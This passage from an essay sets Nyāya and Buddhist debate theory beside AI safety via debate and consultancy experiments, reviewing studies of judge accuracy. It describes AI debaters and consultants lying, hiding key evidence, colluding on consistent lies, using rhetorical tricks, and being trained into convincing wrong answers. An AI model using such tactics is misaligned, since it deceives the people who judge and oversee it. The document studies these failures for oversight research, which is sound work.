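But the penalty for inventing a fault is easier to apply than the penalty for overlooking one. The defender has good reason to expose an invented fault and usually knows his own argument well enough to do it. An overlooked fault is likely to stay hidden, because the defender doesn't want to reveal it and the attacker hasn't seen it. If the critic of a timetable misses that a speaker is double-booked on Tuesday, the organiser can't penalise the omission without first finding the clash or waiting for it to happen.

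### Is pure attack legitimate?

The commentators disagreed about whether a person engaged in vitaṇḍā has a view at all. An objector in the *Nyāya-Bhāṣya* suggests defining vitaṇḍā as debate without a counter-position. Vātsyāyana rejects this because the attacker's criticism can count as his view, and he just doesn't try to establish it. The *Tātparya* adds that the attacker expects his own view to follow once he has refuted his opponent's. Jayanta compares the unstated position to the other hand implied by talk of "one hand".

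That expectation isn't safe, since refuting a proof doesn't refute its conclusion. Even if the scheduling software is unreliable, the timetable may have no clashes. Someone who wins a vitaṇḍā has shown that the defender didn't prove the thesis, but that doesn't justify a judge in accepting the opposite thesis.

The more serious complaint is that vitaṇḍā allows tricks. The *Nyāya-sūtra* defends both vitaṇḍā and jalpa as protecting knowledge of the truth, the way a fence of thorny branches protects sprouting seeds. Sudo's *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory* translates a passage in which Jayanta makes the same case. A respected teacher is sitting with his pupils when an arrogant visitor arrives and mocks the study of logic. The teacher can't remember the proper proof. If he says nothing, his pupils will think the visitor has defeated him, and other people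 will stop following the right path. Jayanta concludes that the teacher should silence the visitor, using cheating techniques if he has to.

This argument takes for granted that the teacher is right. If the visitor is just as sure of his own view, he could use the same reasoning to justify cheating the teacher. The pupils, who can't yet tell a good argument from a bad one, would learn only which of the two was better at tricks. Dharmakīrti rejected the whole arrangement and recognised only vāda, which he described as debate among good people, with no place for sophistry.

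At least one early Naiyāyika, Sānātani, accepted a form of pure criticism without tricks, a truth-seeking discussion in which the attacker leaves his own position implicit. In the fourteenth century, Veṅkaṭanātha rejected a similar proposal because he thought that a truly dispassionate person wouldn't be satisfied with criticising and would want to reach a conviction about the truth. *Indian Logic Part 03*, which covers Jayanta's treatment of vitaṇḍā, gives the term the disparaging translation "Empty Objection-mongering".

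Veṅkaṭanātha's objection seems weak, since a person can sincerely want the truth and know only that a particular argument for it fails. The three kinds of debate differ in whether the attacker must defend a thesis and whether the speakers may cheat. They omit a fourth combination, in which the attacker has no thesis and may not cheat. Sānātani's proposal adds this combination, which is also the one that most resembles what AI researchers want from a critic.

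### Debating to win and debating for the truth

In a 2010 history of early Nyāya debate, which Keating discusses at length, Nicholson argues that the tricks are left over from an older manual for winning contests that the *Nyāya-sūtra* absorbed. He says later commentators found it increasingly hard to explain what such techniques had to do with knowledge or liberation. His model of truth-seeking debate is a staged exchange between a teacher and a pupil. He considers vāda unstable because a debate that nobody can lose is no longer a debate, so the Naiyāyikas had to keep some points of defeat in it.

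The passage leading into the fifth book, which contains the points of defeat, offers other evidence for this history. Preisendanz argues that it came from a different debate text, since it calls friendly debate saṃvāda rather than vāda. The passage also lists suitable partners for friendly discussion: pupils, teachers, companions and other people who seek the highest good, all of them free from envy. None of them sounds like a rival. Bimal Krishna Matilal explained the arrangement more charitably. He thought the compiler introduced the kinds of debate early because they belong with the sources of knowledge, and kept the sophistries for the fifth book so that readers would concentrate on sound method.

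Keating doesn't dispute that the text has layers. He argues that rivals can still debate for the truth, provided both accept rational rules, since even a fight requires some cooperation on how to conduct it. His test case is Jayanta's play *Much Ado about Religion*, in which Saṅkarṣaṇa, a young defender of the Vedas, debates the Buddhist monk Dharmottara. Nicholson doesn't discuss Jayanta, so the two scholars don't directly disagree about the play.

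Some onlookers agree to act as arbiters if the speakers avoid misreadings, false rejoinders, points of defeat, envy, harsh words and frowning. The monk argues that everything is momentary because it exists. Saṅkarṣaṇa replies that this proof can have no supporting example, because a claim about everything leaves nothing outside it to serve as one. The monk answers that he can instead support the rule that whatever exists is momentary by showing that nothing permanent could have any effects. They are arguing seriously about a real difficulty, which supports Keating's claim that opponents can reason properly while trying to beat each other.

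But Saṅkarṣaṇa later sneers and calls the monk a fool, their companions nearly come to blows, and the arbiters tell him that he has talked enough. In the end the monk falls silent, and the arbiters take his silence as agreement. Keating himself concludes that Saṅkarṣaṇa's debating is closer to vitaṇḍā than to vāda, because he mostly attacks and never argues at length for a thesis of his own. The arbiters also share Saṅkarṣaṇa's religion, as did the playwright. Keating's general point still seems right, because a person who wants to win can still give good reasons. But the play is a poor example of it, and as fiction, it can't show how often real opponents kept to the rules.

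### When a debate needs judges

Early Nyāya texts mention an audience, whose main job is to understand what the speakers say. Sudo traces how this audience became a panel of judges. Uddyotakara, commenting on Vātsyāyana's work, held that hostile debates need judges because the speakers want profit, honour or fame, but that a teacher and a pupil don't need judges. Vācaspati agreed, though he saw no need to send judges away if they turned up. Later Naiyāyikas explained that people who want only the truth already have every quality a judge should have.

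By the twelfth century the requirements for judges were strict. Varadarāja wanted an odd number of them, at least three, whom both speakers accepted. The judges had to know both speakers' doctrines, be free from passion and hatred, and be able to remember and explain what the speakers had said. Udayana's list of their duties included fixing the procedure and the order of speaking, weighing each side's merits, telling the loser he had lost, and explaining the result to the public. A separate president, often a king, gave out the honours.

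Judges like Varadarāja's could spot a fault that the attacker had missed, unlike the judge in most AI debate research. The penalty for overlooking faults depends on someone being able to do this. A panel that knew less than the debaters could still enforce the rules against evasion and silence, but it would often have to rely on the speakers to determine whether a reason was fallacious.

Buddhists and Naiyāyikas also disagreed about whom a debater should try to convince. One Buddhist definition, which Uddyotakara criticised, described debate as convincing the head person in the assembly, and the Buddhist Śaṅkarasvāmin defined a demonstration as making something clear to the judges. In vāda, by contrast, the speakers aim to reach certainty themselves. AI debate resembles the Buddhist definitions because its success depends on what the judge ends up believing.

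### Taking turns in the *Kathāvatthu*

In the *Kathāvatthu*, or *Points of Controversy*, a Buddhist book of doctrinal disputes, the speakers share the burden by exchanging roles. According to *Argumentation, Dialogue and the Kathāvatthu* (Ganeri 2001), each dispute has eight openings, each testing a different attitude to the point at issue. If the question is whether lying is wrong, one speaker might hold that it is wrong without qualification, everywhere, always, or in every case, and another might deny any of these claims.

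Ganeri calls the speaker who asks the first questions the "proponent" and the one who answers the "respondent", so his proponent begins the opening as the attacker. Keating uses "proponent" for the speaker who claims the thesis.

The first opening is about whether the soul, or person, "is known as a real and ultimate fact". The questioner belongs to the Theravāda school, which denies this, and the answerer belongs to a school that believes in persons. In the first stage, called the way forward, the answerer agrees that the soul is known as such a fact. The questioner then asks whether it is known in the same way as other real and ultimate facts, and the answerer says it isn't. The questioner tells him to acknowledge his refutation. If the soul is known as an ultimate fact, he argues, it must be known in the way that other ultimate facts are. The answerer has denied that it is known in that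 way, so he can't keep affirming that it is known as an ultimate fact.

Let A be "the soul is known as a real and ultimate fact" and C be "the soul is known in the same way as other such facts". The answerer has affirmed A and denied C. The questioner adds "if A, then C", rewrites this as "if not C, then not A", and concludes not-A. Matilal reconstructed the argument along these lines and treated the "if" sentence as an extra premise. Ganeri prefers to read it as something the questioner draws out of what the answerer has already said. In his view, the aim is to make the answerer take something back, not to disprove A, and an argument at this stage is good if it achieves that.

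The second stage, the way back, reverses the roles. The believer in persons asks whether the soul is *not* known as a real and ultimate fact (not-A), and the Theravādin agrees that it is not. The believer then asks whether it is not known in the same way as other such facts (not-C), and the Theravādin won't accept that. The believer now uses the same form of argument against him, saying that not-A implies not-C, so anyone who won't accept not-C can't accept not-A either.

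Both speakers are now under equal pressure to retract. If the opening stopped there, the burden of proof would be back where it started. In the third stage the believer answers the original argument against him, and in the last two he repeats that this argument fails and that his own succeeds. Neither speaker argues directly for his own position. The believer's case is that nobody has proved him wrong, which Ganeri thinks is reasonable when the debate is about who has the burden of proof.

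On its own, this opening is lopsided, because the speaker who answered first controls the last four stages and has the final word. The second opening restores the balance by starting from the denial, which gives the Theravādin's position the same chance to recover. Each side carries the burden of proof in turn, whereas in Nyāya's vāda both sides carry one throughout. A speaker who relies on a weak form of argument also soon has to face it himself.

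The exchange doesn't settle whether the soul is real, and Ganeri says it doesn't have to, because its purpose is to show what each position commits a person to. In the first opening, each speaker's argument depends on an "if" sentence that the other didn't grant. Someone who thinks that people know themselves in a different way from how they know tables will reject "if A, then C". The format makes this disagreement between the two schools easy to see, but it gives neither school a stage in which to argue for the "if" sentence it needs.

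## Symmetric debate: two advocates with equal and opposite tasks

Irving and colleagues designed their debate game to train AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people can't check for themselves. The two agents each state an answer, then exchange a fixed number of statements. The game is zero-sum and, unlike Nyāya debate, has no list of faults, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge.

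Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, not compare everything about the two places. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should lose, because she would have given up on Alaska. The Nyāya rules also penalised a speaker who abandoned his thesis.

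In the theoretical case for the game, the judge is a computer program, H, that can do only quick calculations. With one agent supplying evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two agents arguing perfectly over enough rounds, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In a debate of two statements about a claim q, the claim wins if Alice has some statement x that makes the judge accept q whatever Bob's reply y, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

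For example, Alice might say how many prime numbers there are up to a million. Bob disagrees, so she has to give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice makes all the claims and Bob only challenges them, so the mathematics supports an asymmetric debate at least as directly as a symmetric one.

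### Why lying should be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, whereas the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If this is true, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat but the judge doesn't. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice honestly says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The researchers played this game only informally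 and found it extremely hard to lie successfully.

"AI safety via debate" also reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which ones to reveal. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Some of that gain came from the judge choosing between only two digits. When the liar made no commitment and won if the judge named any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. This result is a fairer comparison with the 59.4%.

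### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on several assumptions, none of which is guaranteed. The judge must be able to recognise a good refutation and must vote accordingly. The debaters must be about equally able and capable of finding the flaws in each other's arguments, and the one defending a falsehood must be at a disadvantage.

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a true refutation may not persuade them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the human judges seem to have been above that level, since debate corrected many of their false beliefs, but some model judges got worse. Irving and his co-authors had proposed having several judges vote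 as a remedy. When Carro and colleagues tried this with people, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a slightly larger gain than single judges made. No method of combining model judges produced a significant improvement.

How the judge treats a proven lie matters too. In the original proposal, a debater loses automatically if the other side catches them lying. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) dropped this rule in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They point out that, if lies really are easier to refute, an optimal debater should never lie under the rule. They also discuss a worst case in which judges can decide a debate only when one side has proved its answer. In the conference example, an organiser who trusts the debaters can treat a rival's failure to name a clash as evidence that the timetable has none. In the worst case, the organiser lacks that trust,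 so someone still has to check the thousand requirements.

The evidence about the debaters' ability is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from reading comprehension. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among twenty versions of a debater and found that the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive. This is the expected result if skill helps debaters more when they defend a true answer than when they defend a false one. Weak debaters may not help at all. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, earlier experiments found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Even very able debaters can fail against obfuscated arguments.

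Irving and his co-authors wanted to match the debaters evenly by having one model play both sides. Two different models can differ widely in debating skill. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model as judge. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of their simultaneous debates, even though each model argued both sides of every question.

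The same experiments tested whether lying is a handicap. Carro and colleagues argue that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. They identified each model's beliefs by asking the same questions repeatedly and in different words, and found that all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This may not count in debate's favor, because the judge was also a language model and may have shared those beliefs. It chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of who was arguing. When another model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

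Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not converge to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

### What symmetry buys and what it costs

When both advocates have equal tasks, the judge can't tell from the rules who is lying, and neither praise nor criticism is suspicious in itself. By contrast, a judge who knows that a critic's only job is to object may discount its objections or expect every answer to have a fault.

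Each agent also has a reason to expose the other. The designers considered rewarding both agents when both were honest. But the judge cannot independently recognise honesty, so the agents could agree on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded. In a zero-sum game, either agent would gain by revealing the agreement.

In the original game, both agents may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign the speakers two rival answers, of which at most one can be right, so at least one speaker must argue for a falsehood. Carro and colleagues' prompts also forbade debaters to concede. These rules let researchers measure how often the truth wins, but they prevent a debater that notices its own mistake from admitting it.

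A symmetric debate also divides the judge's attention between two cases. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, which gave a lone consultant 300 words per speech and each debater only 150. If one answer contains a subtle error, the debater defending it gets half of the words and would rather discuss something else. The honest debater may also spend part of its half defending its own answer instead of explaining the error.

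### Who speaks last

Even when both speakers follow the same rules, one can have an advantage, most obviously by having the last word. In the game with handwritten digits, moving second was never a disadvantage in theory, because the second player could ignore the opponent's last move and use any strategy that would have won from first position.

In the version of that game with four pixels and no commitment from the liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, those rates rose to 83.8% and 86.7%. Making the liar commit helped the honest debater much more than moving second did, and almost removed the effect of the order.

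Carro and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous speeches in debates between language models. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of them, but in five pairs it won far more.

Some of this difference may have come from the choice of sides. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its own view, and the models often chose the side that would please this judge, although the actual judge had no such views. First speakers therefore often argued against what they believed, which made them less persuasive in these experiments, and the second speaker got the other side. Changing which model went first didn't remove the problem, because the first speaker always chose the sides. Kenton and colleagues found no such effect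 in 2024, so the size of the second speaker's advantage remains uncertain.

Simultaneous speeches prevent either speaker from having the last word, but both final speeches go unanswered, so either speaker can end with a false claim. Irving and colleagues suggested two other remedies. The judge could compare two debates in which the agents take turns going first, which doubles the reading, or give one side extra points, as Go players do to offset the first-move advantage.

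### Swapping sides

One inequality that researchers correct by swapping is the order in which the judge reads the arguments. In simultaneous debates, Khan and colleagues showed the judge each transcript twice, with the speakers' positions reversed the second time. A judge that always preferred the first argument would then give each speaker one vote. This doesn't work for sequential debates, because the second speaker's replies make no sense before the statements they answer, so the researchers have to run a new debate with the other model opening.

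Debates can also be unequal because some answers are easier to defend. Suppose "no" wins 70% of the time, whoever argues for it. If two equally able models each defend "no" in half of the debates, both finish with 50% of the wins. The *Kathāvatthu* applied a similar principle by starting one opening from a thesis and the next from its denial.

Swapping makes the comparison between debaters fairer, but it doesn't make an individual verdict correct. If the organiser prefers one timetable on the first reading and the other on the second, she learns that her judgment is unreliable but still doesn't know which timetable to use.

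### Detective stories and rhetorical tricks

A debater can also exploit the judge without stating a falsehood. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found especially suspicious. In one story, about a stolen necklace, the culprit is a woman whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate, never saw the original story, and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

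The researchers wrote a plain version of each debate and sixteen others in which one side used a rhetorical trick, making 68 debates in all. Half of the tricks helped the speaker who was right and half helped the speaker who was wrong. The table gives the estimated shift towards the side using each trick, in percentage points.

| Trick | What the debater did | Shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
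| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the other side | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Gave a longer argument with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, but together the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a trick and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point shift is half of this gap. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time. The tricks therefore seem to have helped second speakers a lot and first speakers not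 at all, although only 72 people judged the plain versions.

This is good evidence that rhetoric can influence human judges, but weaker evidence against debate. Liu and colleagues first tested the manipulated debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away, so an average trick might have less effect. The verbose speakers also gave an extra reason with supporting facts, which could reasonably persuade someone. Most importantly, the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick. An opponent whose argument had been misrepresented therefore couldn't point this out, though exposing such tricks is the opponent's main purpose in a debate.

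The plain debates may be more worrying, because judges identified the culprit only about half the time, no better than guessing, even though neither side was using a trick. The innocent suspects were unusually tempting, and the debates were short and followed a fixed plan, so judges might do better in other debates.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the speaker accusing the culprit went first and 41% when that speaker went second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, which would contradict the advantage of second speakers among language models. But each story was run in only one order, so the comparison is between two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first and two others in which the innocent suspect's accuser did. The second pair may have been harder. Only running each story in both orders could show whether speaking order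 caused the difference.

The researchers propose checklists and explicit scoring criteria to help judges, but they didn't test any remedy. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. That gap partly reflects which stories had useful physical clues. Warning judges about rhetoric may not help much. Judges who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Half of the tricks supported the true accusation, so a judge who rejected an argument because of its style was as likely to reject a true accusation as a false one.

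## Consultancy: one advocate and no opponent

In consultancy, the judge questions a single speaker, the consultant, who defends a claim without an opponent. Any challenge to the claim therefore has to come from the judge. In the timetable example, a consultant who knows about the double booking on Tuesday has a strong incentive to avoid mentioning it and talk about Wednesday instead.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a comparison for debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. A consultant that has to defend a wrong answer is an extreme form of this problem.

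Without an attacker, nobody can raise empty objections, but the other dishonest strategies become easier. The judge can press an evasive consultant or notice when it contradicts itself, but she has to find hidden flaws on her own. In the 2023 experiments, 52% of the errors in consultancies between people came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem with AI consultants, where human judges most often went wrong by failing to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

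### Assigned, open and double consultancy

In assigned consultancy, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds two variants with a second consultant. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. The only difference from debate is that the consultants can't see or reply to each other's arguments.

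Comparing these protocols in pairs helps to show why debate might do better than a single consultant.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | One case, for the wrong answer half the time | The starting point |
| Open | One case, for the answer the consultant prefers | Against assigned: the effect of letting the speaker choose |
| Ensembled | A case for each answer, read separately | Against assigned: the value of hearing both sides |
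| Double | A case for each answer, read together | Against ensembled: the value of reading them side by side |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | Against double: the value of rebuttal |

### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argued that debate researchers had picked a weak baseline, because nobody would choose to rely on an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. It proposed comparing debate with a consultant who chooses its own side. In this proposal, the judge's only job is to reward the consultant during training for being convincing. After training, the user accepts the consultant's chosen side as the answer.

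Roger thinks the reward can keep even a potentially deceptive consultant honest. Let *r* be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the best case for it, and *w* the probability she gives to the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that. If *r* is greater than *w*, a consultant trained to be convincing gets more reward by arguing for the right answer, whatever it would otherwise prefer.

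Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6. Both numbers are above one half, so an assigned consultant can persuade the judge of either answer. The judge is therefore right only half the time, unless she realises that 0.6 is low for a right answer. An open consultant who knows these numbers picks the right answer every time, but would pick the wrong one every time if the numbers were swapped.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge's reactions are erratic. In a debate, a random reaction can decide the verdict for either side. A consultant who can't predict these reactions does best by choosing the side that is more convincing on average. The consultant can also work out the answer before choosing a side. A speaker who is assigned a side has little reason to begin a long calculation that may support the other one.

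One of the researchers who had used the 50/50 design replied that they meant it to measure how much a protocol helps the judge, not as a practical way of getting answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge can get 90% by deferring to it, which makes differences between protocols hard to see. He added that debaters can choose their answers too, so researchers should compare open consultancy with open debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for working out why debate succeeds or fails.

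Another reply questioned whether *r* is greater than *w* when nobody answers the consultant. A consultant might persuade a non-expert that the square root of 3 is rational, or just as plausibly that it is irrational. In a debate, she would hear both arguments and have to choose between them. If the two arguments are equally persuasive, a deceptive consultant that chooses its side can mislead her every time, while one that is assigned a side can do so only half the time.

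Roger's criticism of the baseline seems right, because beating assigned consultancy doesn't show that debate is the best way to use a model. His alternative depends on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a lie, even when nobody argues against the lie.

### The comparisons from 2023 and 2024

The early experiments that made debate look promising all used assigned consultancy and difficult questions about short stories that were hidden from the judge. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though they still shape how researchers think about the protocols.

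| Study | Speakers | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 77% |

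For the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues recruited nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debating team. Speakers could prove a point by revealing short passages from the story. Judges could stop whenever they liked, and they lost points for each extra round. Debates were only 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quotation, so judges did better in debates with less to read. The researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June, four months after they started collecting debates, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled.

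Debate didn't help when GPT-4 took the speaking roles, but the researchers thought this might change as models became more skilled. In the debates between people, 46% of the judges' errors happened because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should make this mistake less often, while more skilled consultants should be better at hiding evidence.

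Khan and colleagues tested this by having models write up to sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because the consultants defending wrong answers improved the most. This may be because developers had already trained these models to be honest, so they argued well for right answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

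The judge may partly explain consultancy's poor results. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half the consultants are wrong, a judge who agrees with 90% of them can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if every rejection is correct. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained their own judge on human verdicts, so that it no longer leaned towards agreeing.

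They were also the first to show that training models to win debates, rather than only prompting them, can make a judge more accurate. Their debater trained against copies of itself and was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side. On 433 test questions, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version before this training. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, winning about half of their cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not trend upward.

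After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have learned partly what works on the original judge in particular.

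### When the consultant can choose

Debate has an obvious advantage when only the speakers can read the story, since a second speaker can reveal passages that the first left out. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used tasks with hidden texts as well as tasks without hidden information, which covered mathematics, logic, science and other subjects. There were nine tasks in total, with 128 questions each. The speakers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

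Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task: hidden texts, questions without a text, and questions with images. It compared much less well with letting the judge answer alone. On questions without a text, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did about the same. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On questions with images, judges were significantly less accurate after a consultancy than when they answered without help, so debate can beat consultancy just by doing less harm.

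The researchers also simulated open roles, rather than letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. They asked the model each question directly, then kept only the assigned consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and treated the speaker defending that answer as the one who had chosen it.

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, which reduced false acceptances, but it also added some false rejections.

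Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on questions about texts the judge could not see. But a judge who always agreed with the model's preferred answer would have scored 88% on these questions without catching any of the model's mistakes. When the model is usually right, overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a protocol exposes dishonesty.

Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger said he wasn't surprised that open consultants misled judges when the consultants were mistaken. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't reveal errors the model doesn't know it is making. He most wanted to see an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and checked whether it learned to defend answers it thought were wrong.

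Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment comes close to this. They trained a model without an attacker, and the judge's approval rose as correct answers became rarer. Roger himself had pointed out that ordinary RLHF is very similar to open consultancy. The experiment didn't establish whether the model believed its wrong solutions, but in its setting the truth wasn't the easiest thing to argue for.

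### Newer results with people and models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with both kinds of consultancy, using human judges. On COVID-19 claims, where consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, debate had an advantage of 10.0 percentage points. On climate change claims, consultants argued for the answers they preferred, which were right 92.5% of the time, and debate's advantage was only 3.8 points.

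Debate also helped some judges much more than others. On COVID-19, its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people who already held mainstream views. Among sceptics, who presumably had more false beliefs to correct, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Debate's advantage over consultancy sometimes disappears when the judge is a model. Elasky and Nakasako tested two pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate didn't meaningfully improve the judges' verdicts over a matched form of consultancy. Elasky, Naman Goyal and colleagues later found improvements once the judge was capable enough. They used a critic with no rival answer to defend, which the next section covers.

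The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues measured what judges believed before they heard any arguments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and the researchers presented the arguments in both orders, for a total of 200 debates. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after each debate or consultancy, judges chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

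The researchers also recorded each judge's broader belief about the topic. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is more likely to accept that American policy on them in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research. Because the judges were split roughly evenly between true and false beliefs, the researchers could count both the judges a debate misled and those it corrected.

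As the opening section reported, people became significantly more accurate after reading a debate and didn't improve after questioning a consultant. Consultancy made people more confident, which is arguably worse than having no effect. But the debate readers started about ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only about nine points ahead. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, a significant improvement in one group and none in the other is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups would be.

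Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged both debates and consultancies. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy and by a similar amount with debate. The researchers then told it to adopt either the true or the false general belief about each topic before judging. The table shows its accuracy before and after.

| Belief given to the judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
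| False | 11% → 21% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Consultancy pulled both groups towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge gave some weight to whatever the consultant was defending. Debate pushed each group further towards its starting belief, perhaps because hearing a case for both sides gave the judge new reasons to keep its existing view. The changes in the two groups mostly cancel out in the overall averages.

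Some other models behaved differently from Claude Sonnet 4. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9% when they were given beliefs in the same way. Three small open models did not improve significantly, and the accuracy of one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it judged without a supplied belief. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too broad for the larger models. The instructions may also have confused the judges, who had to answer from an assigned perspective but abandon it if the arguments were good enough.

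Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack. The model judges probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, whereas the human judges didn't. This idea would also explain why model judges gained so much from debates about stories they couldn't read.

### Why debate does better than a lone consultant

Debate adds a second source of evidence, lets someone rebut false claims, and ensures that a false case never goes unopposed. These explanations overlap, but some of the experiments help separate them.

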